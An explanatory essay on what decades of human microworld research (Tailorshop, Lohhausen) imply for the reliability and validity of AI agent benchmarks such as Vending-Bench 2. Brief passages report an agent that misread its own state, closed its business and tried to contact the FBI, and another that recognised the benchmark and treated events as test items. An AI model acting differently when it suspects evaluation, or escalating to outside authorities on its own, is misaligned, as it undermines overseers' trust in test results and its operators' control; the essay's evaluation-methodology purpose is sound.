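# What microworld research on human problem solving implies for evaluating autonomous AI agents

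## How people and AI agents are tested in simulated worlds

A microworld is a computer simulation of a changing system, such as a town, a factory or a small company, that a test subject must explore and control. Psychologists have used microworlds since the 1970s to study how people solve complex problems. They put a person in charge of the system for months or years of simulated time, then score the result. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now test AI agents in much the same way. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take many actions in sequence towards a goal. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed software environment where an agent can act and be scored without affecting the outside world.

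A high score on either kind of test may lead people to draw conclusions that go beyond the simulation, such as that a person is good at planning and control or that an agent could run a real business. Psychologists have spent decades working out when such conclusions hold for people. Their findings lead to predictions about agent evaluations, which can be checked against agent data from 2025 and 2026.

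### From puzzles to microworlds

Early research on problem solving relied on puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *Optimization as an Analysis Tool for Human Complex Problem Solving* (Sager, Barth and colleagues, 2011) points out that such puzzles are convenient to score because the experimenter knows the correct solution at every stage.

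Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, write that researchers moved away from puzzles because they were disappointed with an early AI program, the General Problem Solver. Its designers meant it to solve any problem that could be expressed in well-formed formulas, but in practice it handled only well-defined problems, which have a precise goal and a clear set of permitted steps. Dörner and Funke's example is a false equation made of matchsticks, IV = III + III, which the solver must correct by moving one match to make VI = III + III. They contrast it with the conflict between Israel and Palestine, where the parties do not agree on what a solution would look like or how to reach it.

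In the mid-1970s, Dörner and his colleagues in Germany began to study problems of the second sort under the name *komplexes Problemlösen* (complex problem solving). Computers let them simulate problems with some of these qualities in the laboratory, but the simulations were less realistic. *The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making* (Gonzalez, Vanyukov and Martin, 2005) describes this loss of realism as unavoidable.

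In Dörner and Funke's account, a complex problem has five features. It has many variables (complexity), which depend on one another, so a single intervention has several effects (connectivity). It changes over time (dynamics). Some of the variables, or their current values, are hidden from the solver (intransparency). It also has several goals, which can conflict (polytely). As for dynamics, the psychologist Ward Edwards noted in 1962 that an environment may change because of a person's decisions, independently of them, or both.

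Microworlds range in size from Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables, to the later MicroDYN tests, which use systems with only a handful. Researchers have also changed how they define complex problem solving, the ability these tests are meant to measure. In 1995 Frensch and Funke defined it mainly by the formal properties of the task, in which the barriers between the present state and the goal are complex, hidden and changing. Dörner and Funke's 2017 definition also requires that the goals be ill-defined and that routine action not be enough to reach them, and it includes the solver's emotions and motivation as part of the process.

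### The Tailorshop: a person runs a shirt company

Dörner developed the Tailorshop in the 1980s, and psychologists have used it in so many studies that some call it the fruit fly of their field. The player manages a small company that makes and sells shirts for 12 simulated months. Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, count 24 variables, of which the player can see 21 and set 12 directly. Others, such as demand, respond only indirectly. (Sager and colleagues, who reconstructed the rules from the original program code, arrive at 15 decisions and 16 further variables, partly because they list buying and selling separately.)

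Every player starts with ten machines, eight workers, one delivery van, about 80 shirts in stock and roughly 165,775 units of money. Each month the player sets the shirt price, wages, social benefits and the budgets for advertising and maintenance. The player also buys raw material, hires or dismisses workers, buys or sells machines and vans, and picks one of three sites for the shop.

The dynamics, meaning the rules by which the state of the simulation changes, are a set of equations that the program works through once a month. Leaving out a small random term, the equation for the number of shirts the company can produce is:

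*production = (workers or machines, whichever is fewer) × capacity per machine × √satisfaction*

*satisfaction = 0.5 + (wage − 850)/550 + social benefits/800*

The first line makes the variables hard to treat one by one. The player starts with ten machines and eight workers, so two machines stand idle, and an eleventh adds nothing until the player hires more people. Wages work through the second line. If the company pays no social benefits, raising the wage from 850 to 1,125 lifts satisfaction from 0.5 to 1, and production by about 41 per cent. Raw material sets a separate limit on output, so extra machines, workers and wages are wasted if the player has not bought enough of it.

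Selling the shirts follows another equation. Each month the shop can sell at most

*1.25 × (demand/2 + 280) × e^(−price²/4250)*

shirts, provided it has them. At the opening demand of about 767, an increase in price from 50 to 60 cuts this maximum from about 460 shirts to about 355. Advertising raises demand, but with a delay: money spent this month affects sales next month. Vans raise demand as well. The program caps the effect of advertising and, through a modelling error, does not cap the effect of vans, so a player who kept buying vans could in principle drive profits up without limit.

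Some things change even if the player does nothing. Machines lose a tenth of their capacity every month unless the player pays for maintenance, and the price of raw material moves between about 2.7 and 8.3 units of money. The prices look random, but in the version that Sager and colleagues analysed, the program generated the same sequence for every player.

Each month, the player sees the new values of the main variables, with arrows that show whether they rose or fell. The instructions explain what each variable means but not how the variables are connected, so the player has to infer that from the results.

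The instructions tell the player to maximise the value of the company, which includes its cash, machines, vans and stock. Danner and colleagues compare two ways of scoring this. One adds up the monthly changes in value, which equals the final value minus the initial value. The other counts the months in which the value rose, regardless of how much. A player who makes ten small gains and then one ruinous loss scores badly on the first measure but well on the second.

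Sager and colleagues object to judging a player month by month, because a good plan may need early losses. For example, a unit of raw material costs 4 in the first month, but the program values it at only 2 in the company's accounts. A player who stocks up before prices rise therefore lowers the company's value at once, and would lose a point for what may be a sensible decision. Sager and colleagues instead calculate, for every month, the best final result the player could still achieve. Any drop in that figure from one month to the next is the amount lost through the player's decisions.

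### Vending-Bench 2: an agent runs a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent manages a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. Andon Labs is a company that evaluates AI systems. It described the first version of the test in a paper by Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, and then revised the rules, drawing on its experience with real vending machines. (Together with the AI company Anthropic, it has also had an agent run a small shop in an actual office.)

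The agent starts with $500, an e-mail account, a storage space and the machine, for which it pays $2 a day. It has no supplier, so it searches the internet for wholesalers, writes to them and negotiates a price. When goods arrive at the storage space, the agent moves them into the machine. It also has tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Its e-mails do not reach real businesses. In the first version, another AI model wrote the suppliers' replies, using information from the web about the real companies.

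In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, each use of a tool took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, whereas in the Tailorshop a month's decisions take effect together. The agent also had a tool for waiting until the next day. It had to work out how simulated customers responded to its decisions. For each product, an AI model supplied a reference price, the usual volume of sales, and the price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. With an elasticity of −2, a price 10 per cent above the reference would cut sales by about 20 per cent. The program then adjusted the result for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and added random noise.

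Version 2 keeps the basic idea but makes the business harder to run. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent with unreasonable prices or bait-and-switch offers, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. Unlike a Tailorshop player, who manages only a system of equations, the agent must also deal with other parties who want something from it.

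The agent gets some feedback automatically and some on request. In the first version, it received a message every morning about sales and new e-mail, and it could check its stock and cash at any time. It never saw the formulas that determined sales.

The year ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise the score is the final bank balance, which Andon Labs averages over five runs of the simulation. Unsold goods count for nothing. The first version measured net worth instead and valued leftover stock at its wholesale price, much as the Tailorshop gives credit for shirts in the storeroom. An agent that ended the year with a full warehouse could therefore look better under the old rule than under the new one.

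A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, which is long for an agent test. Petersson's 2026 talk *Vending-Bench* lists 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and 175 or fewer for each of the other benchmarks it compares.

Both simulations have many connected variables, change over time and hide their inner workings. They fit the remaining feature of a complex problem, conflicting goals, less well. A player or agent must trade off price against volume, or cash against stock, but these are all means to a single goal, an amount of money. That goal is stated in advance, so neither simulation fully meets the 2017 definition, which includes ill-defined goals.

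### The further parts of an agent test

A person using the Tailorshop simulation already has a memory, a way of reading the screen and a sense of when to stop. Someone has to build these for an agent, and their design choices affect the agent's score.

The model is the trained system that reads text or images and produces the next response. The harness is the software around it that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) stresses that evaluating "an agent" always means evaluating the model and the harness together. In most experiments in the first Vending-Bench, for example, the harness passed only the latest 30,000 tokens of history to the model (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and offered a scratchpad and two databases for everything older. An agent that forgot an order in this test may have had a poor model, or a model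 that made poor use of the notes the harness allowed it.

Tools are the functions through which the model acts, such as sending an e-mail or changing a price. Many sandboxes also contain simulated users. A second AI model plays a customer, or in Vending-Bench a supplier, and responds to whatever the agent writes. The last part is the grader, which turns what the agent did into a score and can be ordinary code, another AI model or a person. A grader can check what Anthropic calls the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, or the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. In Vending-Bench 2, the score is the agent's bank balance at the end.

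Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain what this means for comparing models in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same test. If both ran in the same harness, with the same environment, grader and budget, the difference is evidence about the models, at least under those conditions. If each ran in a harness that its developers had tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems and don't show how much each model contributed. Psychologists rarely have this problem because they cannot give one participant a better memory than another.

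Agents are also tested in settings other than businesses. In code-repository sandboxes such as SWE-bench Verified, the agent repairs a reported fault in real software, and passes if its change fixes the failing tests without breaking others. In customer-service sandboxes such as τ-bench, it handles requests about purchases or flights from a customer played by another model. In computer-use sandboxes such as OSWorld, it operates an ordinary desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. Scripts then check the files, settings and databases it leaves behind. The vending business is much closer to a microworld than a code repository is, because it keeps paying its fee and selling its stock, whereas a repository generally stays as the agent left it while the agent thinks.

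### What it means for a score to measure something

Psychologists judge a test by a small set of properties, and the same ones apply to agents.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between those tested and not chance. In classical test theory, which Danner and colleagues use, each score consists of a true score and an error. The true score is the average that a person would reach over a very large number of attempts, if the attempts did not change the person. Reliability is then

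*variance of true scores / variance of observed scores*

where variance is a measure of how widely scores spread. If observed scores have a variance of 100 and true scores a variance of 60, reliability is 0.6. Luck lowers this figure, but so does similarity among those tested. A benchmark might separate weak agents from strong ones very reliably and still be close to useless for ranking the five best, whose true scores lie near one another.

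To estimate reliability, a researcher needs independent measurements of the same person or agent. The monthly company values in a single Tailorshop game are not independent, because each month starts from the value at the end of the previous one. Asking the person to play again does not fully solve the problem, since they have learned something about the simulation from the first game. Agents are easier to test repeatedly because a tester can clear an agent's memory and restart from the same position as often as the budget permits.

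Most of the remaining evidence consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, describes how closely two sets of scores move together. It ranges from −1, where the scores lie exactly on a falling line, through 0, where they have no linear relation, to 1, where they lie exactly on a rising line. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation that the two sets have in common, which is about 10 per cent for a correlation of 0.31 and only about half for a correlation of 0.7.

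Chance errors pull correlations towards zero, so an unreliable score will usually seem to predict little even when the underlying ability matters. In classical test theory, the highest expected correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is about 0.63 for reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. A correlation also doesn't measure absolute levels. Every agent could earn far less in a real shop than in a simulated one, and the two sets of earnings would still correlate perfectly if one rose linearly with the other.

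Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. No single number can establish it. Danner and colleagues ask whether the Tailorshop has the features of a complex problem, whether its scores agree with those from another simulation that should require the same ability, and whether they differ from scores on an ordinary intelligence test. For Vending-Bench 2, the question is whether a high balance reflects the ability to stay coherent over a long period, as its makers intend, or a narrower skill, such as haggling with a simulated supplier.

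Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. Danner and colleagues used supervisors' ratings and income as the outcomes for employees who played the Tailorshop. The choice of outcome matters because ratings and income may reflect different things. For an agent, the outcome might be a real shop's profit or the number of the agent's code changes that a company keeps.

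Incremental validity is what a score predicts beyond what an established measure does. Suppose that people who do well in the Tailorshop also do well at work. If this were only because intelligent people do well at both, an employer could save time by giving an intelligence test instead. Researchers therefore calculate a partial correlation between Tailorshop scores and work performance, which removes the part that intelligence accounts for. Agents have no agreed intelligence test, but their average result across many other benchmarks could serve as the established measure. A vending-machine score would have incremental validity if adding it to that average improved predictions of an agent's real performance.

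## Studies that repeat the measurement: how reliable one simulation score is

Tailorshop players make decisions for 12 simulated months, so a single game seems to provide 12 measurements of the same person. Danner and colleagues used this in 2011 to estimate how reliable a Tailorshop score is. They tested 158 employees from various companies, recruited through newspaper advertisements around Heidelberg. Their estimate depended on how they scored the games.

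### Two scores from the same games

Danner and colleagues began with the amount by which the company's value changed each month. If players differ in a stable skill, that skill should produce the same underlying change every month, with independent chance errors on top. They used a structural equation model to work out how strongly the months should correlate under this assumption, then compared the predictions with the data. The model fit badly, and no version reached 0.45 on a common index of fit where 1 is perfect. Capping extreme values did not solve the problem, and neither did a looser model that let the size of the true change vary between months.

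The researchers suspect that players had different strategies. Someone who invests heavily in the first month gains little at first and a lot later, while someone who invests steadily gains at a steady rate, so no single monthly figure describes both patterns.

The other score records only whether the company's value rose or fell in a given month. Here the model fitted acceptably, with an index of 0.98, once Danner and colleagues had left out the first month. Stable differences between players accounted for 0.70 of the variance in each month's result, so 0.70 is the reliability of one month. To get from one month to 11, they used the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a test after someone has made it *k* times as long:

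*reliability of k months = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

where *r* is the reliability of one month. With 11 months and *r* = 0.70, this is 7.7/8, or about 0.96. The intelligence test in the same study managed 0.85. (The 0.70 refers to a continuous tendency that the model assumes behind each yes-or-no result, so a plain count of months with a gain is probably somewhat less reliable than 0.96.)

Across the 158 players, the two scores, total change in value and number of months with a gain, correlated at only 0.13, so they shared less than 2 per cent of their variation. An employer who switched from one score to the other would therefore select largely different people from the same games. Part of the disagreement came from seven players who had an extreme result in at least one month. When Danner and colleagues capped those results, the correlation between the total change and performance in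 a second simulation rose from 0.03 to 0.24. Only the number of months with a gain correlated significantly with supervisors' ratings of the players' work.

Vending-Bench 2 scores agents by their final bank balance, which resembles the total change in value. Andon Labs lets leaderboard visitors switch from the arithmetic to the geometric mean of the runs. The geometric mean gives a single unusually profitable run less weight, but it is still calculated from amounts of money.

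### Eleven months or one game?

Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, object to treating the months of one game as separate measurements. They imagine a player who sets up the company perfectly in the first month and then does nothing. This player gets a perfect score for every later month, and arguably deserves it, but those months add no new evidence of skill. Months in the same game resemble one another partly because workers, machines and debts carry over from one month to the next. In a statistical model that treats the months as independent, this resemblance is counted as stable skill, which makes the reliability estimate too high.

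Funke and colleagues were criticising a 2015 study by Greiff and colleagues, which had divided the months of one game into three groups and treated each group as a separate measurement. Their objection also applies to the 0.96, which two of them, Funke and Holt, had helped to calculate six years earlier. Danner and colleagues had removed the most obvious dependence between months by analysing changes in value instead of the values themselves. But a company with too many workers and too few customers in April will lose money again in May unless the player does something about it. Players gained value in fewer than three of the 11 months on average, so many of them were probably stuck with companies that lost money month after month.

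If a player happens to start well and the advantage lasts all year, it raises the score in every month, just as skill would. A single game therefore can't distinguish this kind of luck from skill, even when the model fits well.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that the 0.70 consists of 0.40 for the player's skill and 0.30 for the way this particular game happened to go, and that the remaining 0.30 is chance variation from month to month. The reliability of the 11-month score is then

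*0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30/11) = 0.55*

instead of 0.96. Extra months would hardly help, because even an endless game would only reach 0.57. A second game of 11 months would raise the figure to 0.71.

Measuring the reliability of a score takes at least a second game, but people learn from the first. According to Funke and colleagues, players usually get six simulated months to explore the Tailorshop before the 12 months that count, so the two games are not equivalent measurements. Researchers can also give the same people a different microworld. These questions were taken up long before 2011. *Zur Stabilität und Validität von Handeln in komplexen Realitätsbereichen* (Strohschneider, 1986) addressed the stability of people's behaviour in complex settings, and Rigas, Carling and Brehmer (2002) addressed the reliability of microworld scores.

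The employees in Heidelberg took a second test of this kind, in which they controlled a simulated spaceship and a ground vehicle in 22 tasks, such as landing on a particular planet. Their results correlated at 0.31 with the number of months in which they had made a gain in the Tailorshop. The estimated reliabilities were 0.93 for the second test and 0.96 for the Tailorshop score, which would have allowed a correlation of up to 0.94. So either the 0.96 is too high, or much of what the Tailorshop measures reliably is specific to running that shirt company. In both cases, a high score in one simulation only weakly predicts how the same person would do in another.

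### Where the variation comes from

Classical test theory puts everything other than the true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates this error by source. *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) applies it to tests of how well soldiers do their jobs, where the result can depend on the task, the examiner and the occasion.

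When all agents take the same simulations, the simplest version has three parts. The first is the variance between agents in their average score over all the simulations a tester cares about. The second is the agent-by-simulation variance, which arises because some agents do especially well in one simulation and others in another. The third is the residual, which covers everything else, including differences between runs of the same agent in the same simulation. The difficulty of a simulation does not change the comparison because it affects every agent equally.

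If a tester uses *s* simulations and runs each agent *n* times in each, the generalizability coefficient, which plays the role of reliability, is

*agent / (agent + agent-by-simulation/s + residual/(s × n))*

More runs reduce only the last term, while more simulations reduce both of the error terms. Take three invented variances: 1 for agents, 2 for agent-by-simulation and 2 for the residual. Five runs of one simulation give

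*1 / (1 + 2 + 2/5) = 0.29*

whereas one run in each of five simulations gives

*1 / (1 + 2/5 + 2/5) = 0.56.*

Both plans take five runs, but the second nearly doubles the coefficient. With a single simulation, even an unlimited number of runs would not raise the coefficient above 0.33.

The second variance has to be estimated from data. In performance tests for people it is large, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls the most important empirical result to come out of the theory. A person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get, so a dependable score requires many tasks.

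Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Their main data set contains 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 harnesses (a model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two). Rankings of complete agents, each a particular model in a particular harness, were very reliable, with coefficients between 0.94 and 0.99 depending on the benchmark. Rankings of the models alone were less reliable, with coefficients between 0.15 and 0.84, because a model that leads in one harness may fall behind in another.

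Adding tasks of the same kind did little to make the ranking of models more reliable. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many would raise the coefficient by at most about 0.10, and on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web it would go from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests costs more than $47,000, but about 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach a coefficient of 0.71 for $8,144. These results follow the same pattern as the invented example above, although Hardy and colleagues rarely had repeated runs of the same agent on the same task and so could not isolate the noise between runs.

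### Five years with a vending machine

If agents are like people in this respect, one run of a long simulation should be weak evidence about an agent, however many steps the run contains. A year in Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages, but they are no more independent of one another than the months in the Tailorshop. For example, an agent that settles on an expensive supplier in the first week may still be paying its prices in the summer.

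The original Vending-Bench paper supports this prediction. Backlund and Petersson ran every model five times, starting with $500 each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, but its worst run made no sales and ended at $476. Only three of its five runs made a profit. Those three must have averaged about $3,400, so the overall average describes neither the profitable runs nor the unprofitable ones.

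In its best run, the model tracked its stock and daily sales and found that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered when it had not arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the program kept charging the $2 daily fee, the model tried to contact the FBI. Someone who had seen only one of these runs would have badly misjudged the other.

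A human volunteer also played for five hours and finished with $844, more than any model made in its worst run. But the person played only once, as Backlund and Petersson point out, while each model played five times and so had more chances of a bad run.

These were models from early 2025, and today's are much better at the task. The leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2, as it stood on 23 September 2026, gives an average over five runs for each model, followed by a ± figure:

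| Rank | Model | Average balance | ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| 5 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 |

Andon Labs does not explain what the ± means. It could be a standard deviation, which describes how far single runs typically lie from their average, or a standard error, which describes how uncertain the average is. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with five runs the standard deviation is about 2.2 times as large.

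The available evidence is mixed on whether the reported margin is a standard deviation or a standard error. In the original paper, the shaded bands around the averages showed one standard deviation, but the research group Epoch AI, in *Blueprint-Bench 2*, records a standard error for the results of another Andon Labs test. Developers can easily prevent this confusion by labeling their figures. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn unfamiliar games, states that its ± figures are standard deviations, not standard errors.

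Neither reading can be ruled out, so it makes sense to try both. To compare two models, one divides the gap between their averages by the standard error of that gap, which is the square root of the sum of the models' squared standard errors. With only five runs per model, the result should exceed roughly 2.4 before one can be reasonably confident that the gap is not due to chance.

| Pair | Gap | Gap ÷ its standard error, if ± is a standard deviation | The same, if ± is a standard error |
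|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | $4,333 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | $245 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $1,317 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 | $572 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead of Claude Opus 5 if the ± figures are standard deviations, but not if they are standard errors. None of the other pairs can be separated on either reading, and neither can the five remaining pairs of neighbours in the top ten, where the result never exceeds 0.9. If the figures are standard errors, GPT-6 Astra can be distinguished from Claude Opus 4.7 in third place (2.9) but not from Claude Opus 5 in second, whose runs vary more.

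The leaderboard also allows a rough estimate of reliability. The averages of the top ten models have a variance of about 6.1 million squared dollars. If the ± figures are standard errors, chance accounts for about 1.7 million of this. The reliability is then about 0.72 for the five-run average and about 0.34 for a single run, using the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the estimates are 0.94 and 0.77. Much of this reliability comes from GPT-6 Astra's large lead over the other nine models. Without GPT-6 Astra, the reliability of the five-run average falls to 0.12 if the ± figures are standard errors and 0.82 if they are standard deviations.

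The top ten models are hard to tell apart because they are all good at the task. Chance matters much less across the whole leaderboard, which has more than 60 models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $35 for Grok 4.3 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7, a difference too large to be luck on any reading of the ±. The same post reports that Grok 4.7 is the first Grok model to beat the newest Claude Opus, which averaged $9,235. That gap is only $1,302 between averages of six runs, and the post gives no measure of spread. If the two models varied about as much as those in the top ten, the gap is less than twice its standard error on either reading of the ±, so a second set of runs could well reverse the order.

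### Randomness in other agent tests

Other studies from 2026 suggest that the noise depends on how a test's score is constructed. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. In each task, the agent could use a specialised scientific model but had to get it working by itself. The researchers varied how much the agent knew at the start, how it reasoned, how firmly it was prompted to check its answer, how much time it had and which model it ran on. This produced 432 configurations per task, and they ran each one five times.

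In 42 per cent of cases, the same configuration finished the task in some runs and ran out of time in others. Even among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained only 46 per cent of the variance in scores. The other 54 per cent came from differences between runs of the same configuration. The reliability of a single run's score is therefore 0.46, and averaging five runs raises it to about 0.81. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that about five runs are enough, on average, to compare configurations, though the average for any one configuration remains quite uncertain.

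Some tests are less noisy. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, repeated its whole evaluation three times for two models. The success rates had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points, and the models ranked in the same order each time.

*AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, shows that an agent's total score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks are not. Five runs of the same agent averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Yet of the 32 combinations of a scenario and a simulated user, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The total stayed stable because chance passes and failures tended to offset each other.

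This probably explains much of the difference from Vending-Bench, where each run has only one business. If that business goes wrong early, no separate task can make up for the loss. The prediction from the Tailorshop therefore holds best for long simulations with a single final score, and much less well for tests that add up scores from many short, separate tasks.

How much a score varies between runs also depends on what the task requires for success. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. On one problem, the gain came mainly from switching to a stronger underlying model, and four runs produced improvements of 44 to 48 per cent. Another problem depended on a non-obvious reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in two of the four runs, and its results varied far more.

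### What resetting an agent does not solve

One could reply that reliability depends only on budget, because a tester can reset an agent and run it again, which isn't possible with a person.

This is right about the noise between runs, and it is an advantage. Reruns are separate measurements, unlike the months within a game, and they show directly how much of a result was luck. But they can be expensive. If Claude Opus 5 really is $245 better than Claude Opus 4.7, it would take about 385 runs of each model for the gap to reach twice its standard error, even if the ± figures are standard deviations. A run with the newer Opus 5.5 costs $476 in fees, and at that price 385 runs would cost more than $180,000 per model.

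Some errors remain however often the tester repeats the run. An agent that is unusually good at haggling with the simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench will have that advantage in all 385 runs. More runs make the average score more precise, but as a measure of running businesses in general it stays off by the same amount. In generalizability theory, reruns reduce the residual error but not the agent-by-simulation variance. They also don't remove an advantage that a model gets from a particular harness.

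An agent may also already know the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, November 2026) relays a report by Andon Labs that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it, including which figures determine a product's sales. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It also ordered in small quantities, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. It is unclear whether its suspicion caused the poor result. But wiping an agent's memory between runs removes only the notes it made during the test, not what the model learned in training.

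Evaluators who rerun a test must also decide how to combine the results. A scientist who wants one good idea can run an agent four times and keep the best answer, and *Automating ML for Science* judges agents in a similar way. A shop owner gets only one attempt at each year, so they also need to know how much the agent's results vary between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure that suits this case, the chance that an agent succeeds several times in a row. It first excludes runs that failed because of the test equipment, such as when the sandbox crashed. If an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of the remaining runs, and the runs are independent, it will succeed five times in a row only about a third of the time.

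## Studies that correlate scores with intelligence, other simulations and other benchmarks

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. If microworlds measure an ability to plan and control, people who do well in one should also do well in others. They should probably also do fairly well on intelligence tests, since both require reasoning. The best-known early microworld study found no link between scores and intelligence, and psychologists argued for decades about why.

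### The mayors of Lohhausen

Dörner and three colleagues published the study in 1983. Each of their 48 participants governed Lohhausen, the simulated town with more than 2,000 variables, as mayor for ten simulated years over eight two-hour sessions. Their instructions were to look after the town's prosperity in both the short and the long term. Funke writes in *Solving Complex Problems* that the study produced about 100,000 data points per person.

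A town's prosperity is harder to score than a shirt company's value. The researchers picked 17 core variables and had five experimenters and a group of laypeople rate how these had developed under each mayor. The two groups largely agreed, which the researchers took as a sign that the ratings were sound. Funke (1983), in *Einige Bemerkungen zu Problemen der Problemlöseforschung*, doubted this. He thought experts should notice things laypeople miss, so the agreement might only mean that both groups had looked at whether the curves went up or down.

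The researchers combined objective and subjective measures into a single criterion of success. This criterion did not correlate substantially with either of two intelligence tests, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices and Cattell's Culture Fair Test, but it did with self-confidence and with the experimenters' impression of a participant's intelligence. Dörner and Funke later wrote that the people who succeeded were those who could stay calm and switch easily between analytic and more holistic thinking.

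But some of these better predictors are suspect. Experimenters who have watched someone run a town well may judge that person intelligent for that reason. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.57, was a questionnaire about how people steer their own thinking. Funke suspected that it worked only if people filled it in after the simulation, when they could draw on that experience, so he gave it to Tailorshop players before and after the game. Its two scales together correlated with success at 0.18 before and 0.27 after, neither statistically significant.

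### Why a real link might not show up

Dörner's group concluded that running a complex system takes an ability that intelligence tests don't measure, and called it operative intelligence. An early Tailorshop study seemed to support them, because scores correlated with intelligence only among players who had a diagram of the system. But Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) point out in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* that nobody had shown that scores on different simulations correlated with one another or predicted anything in real life. A missing correlation with intelligence can't establish a new ability on its own, since random numbers don't correlate with intelligence either.

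The Lohhausen score may have been too noisy. Funke complains that the researchers never considered how reliable it was. Some of the noise could have come from the experimenters, who relayed information between the participants and the computer. A participant who asked about the state of the machines would be told it was "mediocre", while one who asked how many machines were fully working would get the exact number.

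Classical test theory gives the amount by which noise shrinks a correlation, an effect known as attenuation:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)*

Suppose that the true correlation between intelligence and success is 0.6, and that the simulation score has a reliability of 0.4 and the intelligence test one of 0.85. The researcher will then see, on average,

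*0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.85) = 0.35.*

A study of 48 people would fail to detect a correlation of 0.35 about three times in ten. Students also differ less in intelligence than the general population, which lowers the correlation. If their test scores spread only 60 per cent as widely as the general population's, the correlation drops to about 0.22, and the same study would miss it two times in three. The Lohhausen result is therefore compatible with a fairly strong link. A replication could have helped settle the matter, but Funke knew of none.

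In 1983 Funke looked for the missing correlation between intelligence and Tailorshop scores. He gave Raven's test to 105 first-year psychology students and invited the top and bottom quarters to play, which makes a correlation easier to detect but exaggerates its size. He obtained usable data from 48 of them and scored each game in two ways. The older rule counted the months in which the company's cash rose, so a player could lose a point by buying a machine. Funke's own rule counted the months in which the company's total value rose, including machines, vans and stock. When 14 of them played again two weeks later, their two results correlated at 0.20 under the cash rule and 0.80 under the total-value rule.

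The effect of intelligence depended on the rule as well. By total value, the intelligent group gained in 3.96 months on average and the other group in 2.25. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, while Funke's figures for the cash rule give only 0.14, which is nowhere near significant. Attenuation predicts the same drop:

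*0.28 × √(0.20/0.80) = 0.14*

Such an exact match must be partly luck, because the reliabilities come from 14 volunteers. Funke had also changed the game by displaying variables that the original hid and letting players use the computer themselves. He concedes that these changes may have helped the more intelligent players, but they can't explain why two ways of scoring the same games gave different results.

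A link can also weaken or disappear because the two measures differ in breadth. The psychologist Werner Wittmann argued that a predictor and an outcome correlate best when they are equally broad, a principle he called Brunswik symmetry. A general intelligence test covers many abilities, some of which are of little use in running a shirt company. Suppose a test adds up four unrelated abilities with equal weight, and only one of them matters for the simulation, where it correlates with success at 0.6. The total will then correlate with success at 0.6/√4, or 0.3, even without measurement error.

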